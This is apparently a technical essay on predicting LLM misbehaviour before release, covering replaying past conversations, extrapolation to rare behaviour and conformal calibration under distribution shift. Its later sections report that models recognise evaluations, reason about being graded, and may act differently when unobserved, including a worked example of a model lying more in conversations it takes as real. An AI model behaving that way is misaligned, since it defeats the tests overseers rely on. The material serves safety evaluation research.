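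The strength of this evidence depends partly on when the forecasts were made. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March, before the release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Later they corrected two errors in the baselines. The p-value for the comparison with the Challenging Prompts baseline was 0.13 for the March forecasts, 0.006 for the April ones and 0.047 after the corrections. Williams and colleagues do not call the final result confirmatory. Only the March forecasts could have informed the release decision, and they did not significantly beat either baseline.

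### Predicting the direction of change

A release decision may only require knowing whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more common. To predict this, Williams and colleagues compared simulated rates for the old and new models, so flaws that affect both simulations largely cancel. Among the disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the replay predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts.

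These 13 cases come from three releases. A forum post with the paper's title, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, attributes the percentages to GPT-5.4 alone, but for that release both methods predicted the direction of change correctly in 7 of 9 cases when small changes are included. Three of the six mistakes by Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer on the test, so it could only predict a tie. Without the extremism cases, the replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, Challenging Prompts was right in 9 of 14 cases and the replay in 8.

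Comparing two simulations could also improve the forecast rates. GPT-5.2's simulated harassment rate was 37.6, while its real rate was 56.0. Scaling the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same ratio raises it from 36.5 to 54.4, closer to the observed 63.4. Across the nine disallowed-content categories with published figures, though, this correction reduces the typical error only from a factor of 1.48 to 1.39.

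### Where the errors came from

After the release, Williams and colleagues could replay GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which let them split each error into two parts. The environment error is the difference between this replay and GPT-5.4's real replies, and it measures how well the simulated product matches the real one. The prefix error is the difference between replaying GPT-5.2's conversations and replaying GPT-5.4's, with GPT-5.4 writing the reply in both cases, and it measures the distribution shift in the conversations. Both errors are expressed as ratios that multiply to give the full error, so they can partly cancel.

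Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the replies were generated with different software from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed this. The sim-to-real gap that spoiled the satellite images therefore also occurs when real conversations are replayed, because their surroundings are still simulated.

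The factor of 2.5 is more interesting for a representativeness claim because it covers everything that changed between the two sets of conversations, including the users, the earlier replies and the season. Few of the other cases have a direct measurement of this kind. But this one comes from a single release, in which a model was replaced by a fairly similar one, and Williams and colleagues warn against reading it as evidence about sudden jumps in what a model can do.

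OpenAI has continued to use the method. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median environment error of 1.2 for GPT-5.5, which suggests that the repairs helped. It forecasts that with GPT-5.6 Sol, disallowed sexual content will rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and bad mental-health replies will fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. Only these two changes were significant at the 10% level. OpenAI did not correct for the number of categories, so with ten categories it should expect about one false alarm even if nothing had changed.

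The forecasts in the GPT-5.5 card remain unchecked because the replay software had changed so much that OpenAI considered a fair comparison with real use infeasible. Each improvement to the method makes it harder to build the track record a reviewer would need to judge the next forecast.

### A margin for the forecast

The sampling error of these forecasts is small. If the fabricated-facts forecast is based on 200,000 replays, about 254 of them contained fabricated facts, and the 95% interval is roughly 112 to 143 per 100,000. The observed rate was 322 per 100,000, so a safety case that used this interval as the uncertainty about real use would have been badly wrong.

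Split conformal prediction could turn the earlier errors into a more realistic margin, using the 20 ratios in the last column of the table as nonconformity scores. For 90% coverage the threshold is the 19th smallest ratio, 3.5, and for 95% it is the largest, 21. If a safety case has to show that harassment stays under 100 per 100,000, the forecast of 36.5 is well within the limit, but the 90% upper bound is 3.5 times the forecast, or 128, which exceeds it.

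Even this margin rests on too strong an assumption, because the 20 ratios come from one release, one replay environment and one population of users. For a claim about the next release, the exchangeable units would have to be releases. The study covers three, two of them in hindsight, and a 90% threshold would require nine.

Replies are also grouped by user. Williams and colleagues calculate their error bars as if each reply were independent, but one persistent user can produce many violations. GPT-5.4's hate rate corresponds to about 273 flagged replies, which gives a relative standard error of 6%. If those replies came from 60 users who each contributed about the same number, and each user's replies were always flagged or not flagged together, the relative standard error would be 13%. Removing account identifiers protects users but makes it difficult to group replies by user.

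### Whether the model notices

A replay has a clear advantage over written tests because models often recognise such tests and may behave better in them, which changes the relation between prompt and reply. Williams and colleagues used three measures of test awareness in GPT-5.2. They asked the model to classify a finished conversation as real use or an evaluation, and they searched its reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment and for thoughts about how someone might oversee or grade it, which they call metagaming.

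| Measure | Real use | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Model classifies the conversation as an evaluation | 5.4% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

Replayed conversations stayed within a factor of 2.6 of real use on all three measures, and the model classified 5.1% of them as evaluations. The model often recognized traditional tests by their exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

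The question was whether a conversation looked like a test, so the similar percentages do not establish that a model can't tell a replay from a live conversation. The comparison also used GPT-5.2 on its own conversations. Before a release, the candidate model continues a conversation in which another model wrote the earlier replies, and it might notice the difference in style.

A reply under the forum post points to another possible difference between the replay and real use. Models sometimes mention being tested when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, and a replay without simulated tools may have slightly fewer of these surprises.

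### Coding agents and public conversations

Conversations that involve tool use are much harder to replay, because an agent's next step depends on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could also cause the harm the forecast is meant to anticipate. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tool results when they replayed about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. To make the results realistic, they gave GPT-5.4 the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only versions of network services.

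They then showed another GPT-5.4-based program a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. The second figure is nearly chance, but as with the classifier tests on medical scans, a better judge might still have found a difference. The test also used only sessions for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code.

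Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 gave misbehaviour rates close to the real ones. Most kinds of misaligned behaviour were forecast to become more common with GPT-5.5, but Williams and colleagues do not give observed rates for comparison. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, replays also supplied many of the observations behind OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol goes beyond what users intend more often than its predecessor.

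Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat replay correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found much larger errors for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to agents and tools. They put the ratio at about 37, which is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all misalignment categories unless a few extreme cases dominate.

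### What old conversations leave out

The new model writes only one reply in each replay. If a user asks for something forbidden, the old model may refuse and the user may give up. A new model that complies will get follow-up requests and may comply with those too. The replay counts one violation where real use might contain five. This could have caused some of the underestimates in the GPT-5.4 table, although the poor replay environment explains them equally well.

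Harm that builds up over a long conversation is also difficult to detect by replay. Emotional reliance, in which the model encourages a user to depend on it, probably develops over many replies, but a replay tests only how the new model responds to a relationship that the old model shaped. The forecast rate of emotional reliance was a third of the observed rate. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. This is somewhat reassuring, but a simulated user may be less attached to the model than a real one.

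Users change what they ask once they know what a new model can do. If the model is reliable at long tasks, people will give it longer tasks and more access to their accounts. None of these requests appear in the old logs, so reweighting cannot add them. OpenAI names this adaptation as a major concern. The replays of GPT-5.4's own conversations include the effect of adaptation over the first three weeks, but habits may take longer to change.

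Traffic also drifts when the model stays the same. The GPT-5.4 forecast used conversations from 11 December to 31 January, including the Christmas holidays, and the outcomes came from 12 to 26 March, so the conversations were about six to fifteen weeks older than the period they were meant to represent. Williams and colleagues found that the typical category varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, but the most changeable categories varied more between models. Changes to ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation, may explain part of this variation. The researchers suggest using only the most recent conversations, which would reduce drift but leave less data on rare behaviour.

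OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, and a 95% chance would require about 30 million replays.

An audit needs more than one case of an unknown kind of misbehaviour to find it. In their test on real GPT-5.4 conversations, Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit finds any new kind that occurs at least ten times, and that there are at most ten new kinds. Under these assumptions, an audit of 700,000 conversations can rule out new kinds with a rate above about 2.9 per 100,000 at 95% confidence, and theirs found no new kinds.

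What a search of replays finds before a release also depends on the environment. Williams and colleagues tested the audit in hindsight and found that it would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. But if the behaviour had first appeared in GPT-5.4, the audit could easily have missed it. The real rate in GPT-5.4 was 35.2 per 100,000, far above the limit, while the replay produced the behaviour at a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, or about three times in 200,000 replies.

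### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, try to forecast rare behaviour from a small sample. For each query they estimate the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that doesn't produce the behaviour in one attempt may still have a probability of 0.1%, so the estimates can show how close the model came to failing even when the sample contains no failures.

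The largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Their method predicts this growth as follows:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each of m queries.
2. Convert it to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

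In extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, the upper tail of many distributions approaches such a line, although other shapes are possible. Along the line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by the same number. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. Then −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives 3.9, or a probability of about 2%, for the highest of 100,000 queries.

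Jones and colleagues tested the method on attempts to get dangerous chemical and biological information out of Claude models. A version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The average absolute errors were below 0.02 because most of the probabilities were tiny. Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases and the simpler method in 72%. A forecast of the share of queries above a given risk level was off by a factor of about six on average.

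A second test used multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with 100,000 different system prompts. Forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose the misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no prompt in the sample had made that answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This holds in their tests because they drew both sets from the same batch. They do not study distribution shift, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. They add that forecasts based on ten queries are sensitive to which queries are sampled.

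The highest probabilities are far more sensitive to a shift than an average rate is. In the example with a forecast of 2%, suppose that one real query in 5,000 comes from a skilled attacker whose queries succeed half the time, and the evaluation contains none of these queries. The total variation distance between the two distributions is only 0.0002. Yet about 20 of every 100,000 real queries would come from such attackers, so the highest elicitation probability would be 50%. Drawing the evaluation queries from real use would not reliably solve the problem, because a sample of 1,000 would contain no attacker 82% of the time, in which case the fitted line would look the same.

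Jones and colleagues suggest building evaluation sets from past usage or a small trial release, and replayed conversations would be a natural source. A developer could sample many replies to each old conversation and extrapolate from the riskiest conversations. But the measured prefix error of up to 2.5 applies to the average rates of fairly common behaviour. The extrapolation depends on the riskiest conversations, and nobody has measured how much those change from one model to the next.

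## Prompt sets built without access to user traffic

OpenAI could replay its users' conversations because it stores them. Academic groups, outside auditors and firms that build on someone else's model usually have no such logs, so they have to calibrate on published questions or questions written for the purpose, and then argue that these resemble what users will ask.

### Conformal factuality

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, delete doubtful claims from a model's answer until the rest is probably all true. Their method, conformal factuality, has four steps:

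1. Let the model answer a question, and have a language model split the answer into separate claims.
2. Score each claim, for example by counting how many of five fresh answers to the same question also make it.
3. For each calibration question, find the lowest cut-off at which every claim that survives is true. This cut-off is the nonconformity score.
4. Take the threshold from the sorted scores as usual, and delete all claims below it from new answers.

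If the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, the probability that the shortened answer contains no false claim is at least 1 − α. An empty answer counts as correct.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested their method on the first 50 entries from each of three public sets: people to write biographies of (FActScore), queries typed into Google (Natural Questions) and maths problems (MATH). They checked GPT-4's claims by hand. For biographies, the method deleted about half the claims, and the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 30% to 80%. Over 1,000 random splits of each set into halves, the share of correct answers averaged close to the target, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

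As with the shuffled driving scenes, that agreement is weak evidence about coverage for real users. With 25 questions for calibration and 25 for testing, the rank argument implies that measured coverage has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points at a 90% target and 11 at an 80% target, whatever the questions are about.

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, calibrated on thousands of questions. Their medical questions came from four published sets. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered these questions and also checked each claim in its answers against a reference answer, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes. In one set, physicians wrote 201 of the 1,077 reference answers, and a language model wrote the rest.

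In their second test, a model wrote short biographies of 8,516 people sampled from Wikipedia. With a single threshold, the error rate depended on how many views a person's page received, and the answers were less reliable for people who probably appear less often in the training data. A sample of pages gives an obscure footballer the same weight as a president, whereas users probably ask about the president more often. A single threshold set on this sample would be stricter than real use requires, but only because the sample happens to overrepresent the people for whom answers are less reliable.

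Cherian and colleagues' remedy guarantees the error rate within each group of pages, so the guarantee holds even if users change how often they ask about each group, provided the questions within each group stay the same. The researchers acknowledge that their theory assumes independent prompts from one distribution, and that new prompts may not be comparable with old ones if users' behaviour changes.

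### Thresholds moved to other topics

Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, set a single threshold on questions about inventions and landmarks together. The answers met the reliability target overall, but those about inventions exceeded it and those about landmarks fell short. A user who asks only about landmarks therefore gets answers below the target, even though the calibration data included both topics.

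Leaving the new topic out of calibration is a harsher test. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) calibrated on one subject of the multiple-choice set MMLU and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. All 16 models had pairs with coverage well below the 90% target, and several models fell short of it on more than half of the pairs.

The questions can also stay the same while the model changes. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) calibrated on Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled GPT-4 claims, then filtered the answers of a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The share of correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly on maths. Published labels for an older model are therefore a poor substitute for new ones.

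Related methods show how much the choice of public calibration set matters. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) selects passages that bear on a claim, with a 90% coverage target. When calibrated on the fact-checking set FEVER, the method covered 77.9% of cases from a similar set, VitaminC. It covered only 83.3% of cases from FEVER itself, so the change of dataset did not cause more than half of the 12-point shortfall. When calibrated on VitaminC and tested on FEVER, it covered 93.5%. In *SCOPE* (2026), a language model judges which of two answers is better, and may abstain. A threshold from an easy benchmark produced error rates of up to 20% on harder ones, twice the target, while thresholds from the harder benchmarks produced error rates of 3.5% to 6.7% on the easy one.

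A threshold set on harder questions tends to be safe on easier ones, so a team without logs might calibrate on difficult questions. But it has to know which questions are hard for its model. Small public sets remain common. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna with 30 calibration questions from each of three public sets. At a 95% target, the threshold was the most extreme of the 30 scores.

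### Public chat logs and published usage

Two large public datasets contain real conversations between people and chatbots. *WildChat* (2024) collected about a million between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, through a website on Hugging Face, to people who agreed to have their conversations published. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected from about 210,000 IP addresses between April and August 2023. They took place on a demonstration page for the open model Vicuna and on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models.

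The users in both collections were self-selected. Free access to GPT-4 attracts people who would otherwise have to pay for it, and a comparison site attracts people who want to try out chatbots. Someone who wants a private answer about an illness has a reason to avoid both.

Providers publish summaries of their traffic that can serve as a rough operational profile. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI and academic co-authors, reports that writing made up about 24% of messages from consumer accounts in mid-2025 and programming 4.2%. Anthropic's first *Economic Index* report, from February 2025, found that computer and mathematical tasks made up 37.2% of conversations with Claude. No single public prompt set could therefore match the traffic of both products.

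The next table compares *WildChat*'s classification of English conversations with the ChatGPT figures. The error rates, which are invented, are the share of filtered answers that still contain a false claim.

| Kind of request | Share in *WildChat* | Share in ChatGPT | Weight | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 61.9% | 24.0% | 0.39 | 5% |
| Programming | 6.7% | 4.2% | 0.63 | 30% |
| Everything else | 31.4% | 71.8% | 2.29 | 15% |

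The error rate is 9.8% on the *WildChat* mix, which meets a 10% limit, but 13.2% on the ChatGPT mix. If programming made up 37.2% of requests, as in the Claude figures, and the rest kept its *WildChat* proportions, the error rate would be 16.4%. The team can correct for the change in mix by weighting each calibration score, as with the delivery robot's rainy trips, which makes the threshold stricter.

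The correction costs precision. The effective sample size of weighted data is

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

For 1,000 *WildChat* conversations this gives about 570 with the ChatGPT weights and 400 with the Claude weights.

The weights also depend on how two classifiers sorted the conversations. If OpenAI's classifier would count a quarter of *WildChat*'s writing requests as practical advice, the weight of "everything else" falls from 2.29 to 1.53.

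Even exact weights correct only the mix of topics. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) proves that weighting restores coverage when deployment is a new mixture of the same domains, and it takes the distribution inside each domain as unchanged. Without that assumption, write p_k for the share of topic k in use and D_k for the largest gap between the score curves of old and new conversations on that topic. Then

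coverage in use ≥ weighted calibration coverage − Σ p_k D_k

If every topic has a gap of 0.05, a 90% guarantee becomes 85%, however well the topics match.

Such gaps are likely. A programming request in 2023 was often a pasted fragment of code, whereas one in 2026 may involve an agent working through a whole project. Conversations on the same topic also differ in language, length and how persistent the user is. In public logs, the earlier replies in each conversation come from older models. These gaps may be one reason why OpenAI's forecasts from replayed *WildChat* conversations were less accurate than those from recent ChatGPT conversations.

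### Red-team and model-written prompts

Red-teamers write prompts that try to make a model misbehave. Developers also have models write thousands of test prompts, as Jones and colleagues did with queries about dangerous substances. Each prompt should be weighted by its frequency in real use divided by its chance of appearing in the test set, but nobody knows this ratio for invented prompts.

Suppose a test set has 200 prompts for each of five kinds of attack, and the model fails on 40 prompts of one kind and on none of the others. The average failure rate of 4% applies only if the five kinds are equally common, a mix the test designers chose. If real attackers use only the successful kind, they succeed 20% of the time. The 20% rate is the useful figure because, apart from sampling error, it is an upper bound on the failure rate for any mix of these five kinds.

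The number of failures also depends on the share of messages that are attacks. At a 20% success rate, attacks add 20 failures per million messages if one message in 10,000 is an attack, and 2,000 if one in 100 is. A safety case can state the result as a function of this share and leave the provider to supply the figure.

A wrong guess about the share of false claims can break a conformal guarantee. In their conformal factuality study, Chen and colleagues replaced a quarter of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. When the calibration data contained 10% such claims, the proportion of correct answers stayed far below the target. With 25% or 50%, it rose to about the target, but the filter deleted everything from many more answers. Overestimating the share is therefore safer than underestimating it, but it produces more empty answers.

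Thousands of model-written prompts may be variations on a few ideas, in which case the effective sample size is much smaller than the number of prompts. The set will also lack any kind of input the model never produced, and weighting the prompts cannot make up for that.

### Prompt Risk Control

Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, consider a company choosing among several versions of the instructions that precede every user query. The company wants a version that rarely produces bad responses, but the one with the best average can still give some users very poor answers. Zollo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper confidence bound on a chosen measure of risk for each version, and the company picks a version whose bound is acceptable. The measure may be the average loss or one based on the worst responses.

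They extend the bounds to deployments where queries follow a different distribution. The adjustment needs the likelihood ratio w(x) between use and the validation data for each query x. One way to use it is rejection sampling:

1. Estimate w(x) for every validation query, and let B be the largest value.
2. Keep each query with probability w(x)/B and discard the others.
3. Calculate the ordinary bound from the queries that remain, which follow the distribution in use.

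About n/B queries remain. With the weights in the table, B is 2.29, which leaves about 440 of 1,000 queries. With the Claude share of programming, B is 5.6 and about 180 remain. If none of those 180 produces a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.7% on the failure rate, compared with 0.3% for no failures in the original 1,000.

As with the satellite images, the usual estimate of the ratio comes from a classifier. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* takes this approach, representing each prompt as a list of numbers and weighting the calibration scores accordingly. On the MMLU pairs, this raised every model's median coverage but made the prediction sets somewhat larger. The method needs no labels from the new domain, but it needs a batch of prompts from it, which a team without logs lacks. Published topic shares are a crude replacement because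 they give every query within a topic the same weight.

The method also assumes that a given query is as likely to produce a bad response in use as in testing. A model that behaves differently when it detects signs of testing violates this assumption.

### Models that recognise tests

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They measured success by the AUROC, the probability that a random test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.83, and people reached 0.92. In agentic tasks, the best model reached 0.95.

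*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with newer models and benchmarks, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest, and the newest model in each company's family did best. The transcripts differ from those in the earlier study, so the scores don't show whether models improved between the two.

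Such scores limit how similar the tests and the real conversations can be. Let A be the set of transcripts that a classifier labels as tests. The true-positive rate is the probability of A among tests, and the false-positive rate is the probability of A among real conversations. Since A is one event, the total variation distance (TV) between tests and real conversations is at least the difference between these rates:

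TV ≥ true-positive rate − false-positive rate

This holds for any classifier, whether a model, a person or a simple rule. For example, Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of traditional test conversations as evaluations, against 5.4% of real ones, so the distance is at least 0.93, apart from sampling error.

An AUROC also implies a limit. If the two rates never differ by more than J at any cut-off, the AUROC is at most 1 − (1 − J)²/2. Turning this around gives

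TV ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUROC))

| Judge | AUROC | Total variation distance is at least |
|---|---|---|
| People, Needham and colleagues | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Needham and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Best model on agentic tasks, Needham and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Li and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Lowest-scoring models, Li and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.31 |

Under the inequality from the first section, the failure rate in use is at most the tested rate plus this distance. With a distance of 0.53, even a test with no failures would leave a limit of at least 53%, which is useless. But a low score gives no more assurance than a passed shift test, and a model may also lie about what it notices. Li and colleagues point out that nobody has yet tested whether models answer this question honestly.

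The distances are between transcripts, which include the replies. If the same model wrote the replies in both groups, the distance between the prompts must be at least as large. If different models wrote them, part of the distance may come from their styles. Li and colleagues found that judges of every family considered conversations written by Claude models more realistic than those by GPT or Gemini models. Which model wrote a conversation explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores on real conversations. The effect remained even when Li and colleagues regenerated the last nine messages with the judging model, much as deployment simulation does.

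A model's ability to recognise tests does no harm if it behaves the same way regardless. Li and colleagues measured only recognition, but they cite experiments in which changing a model's internal signals of being tested also changed its safety-relevant behaviour. A model may behave better in a test because it is being watched, or worse because it treats a simulation as having no consequences.

Suppose a test set has the same topics as real use, in the same proportions. A model recognises 95% of the test conversations as tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests. It lies in 2% of the conversations it takes for real and in none of the others. It therefore lies in 0.1% of test conversations and 1.9% of real ones, a rate 19 times higher. Reweighting the topics does not close this gap, because the gap is the same within every topic. To a team that records only topics, the relation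 between prompt and reply appears to have changed between testing and use.

The team could instead weight by recognisability, giving a weight of 19 to each test that the model takes for real. This corrects the estimate, but 1,000 tests then provide only as much information as about 55 unweighted ones. The team would also need to know which tests the model takes for real, and the model's answers when asked may not be accurate. If the model recognises every test, as GPT-5.2 did with some traditional evaluations, weighting cannot correct the estimate.

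An evaluator without logs has trouble even measuring how much a prompt set differs from user traffic, because the comparison needs real conversations. Li and colleagues took theirs from public sources, such as shared chat links and coding sessions that users had published. They write that this pool is unlikely to match any provider's traffic.
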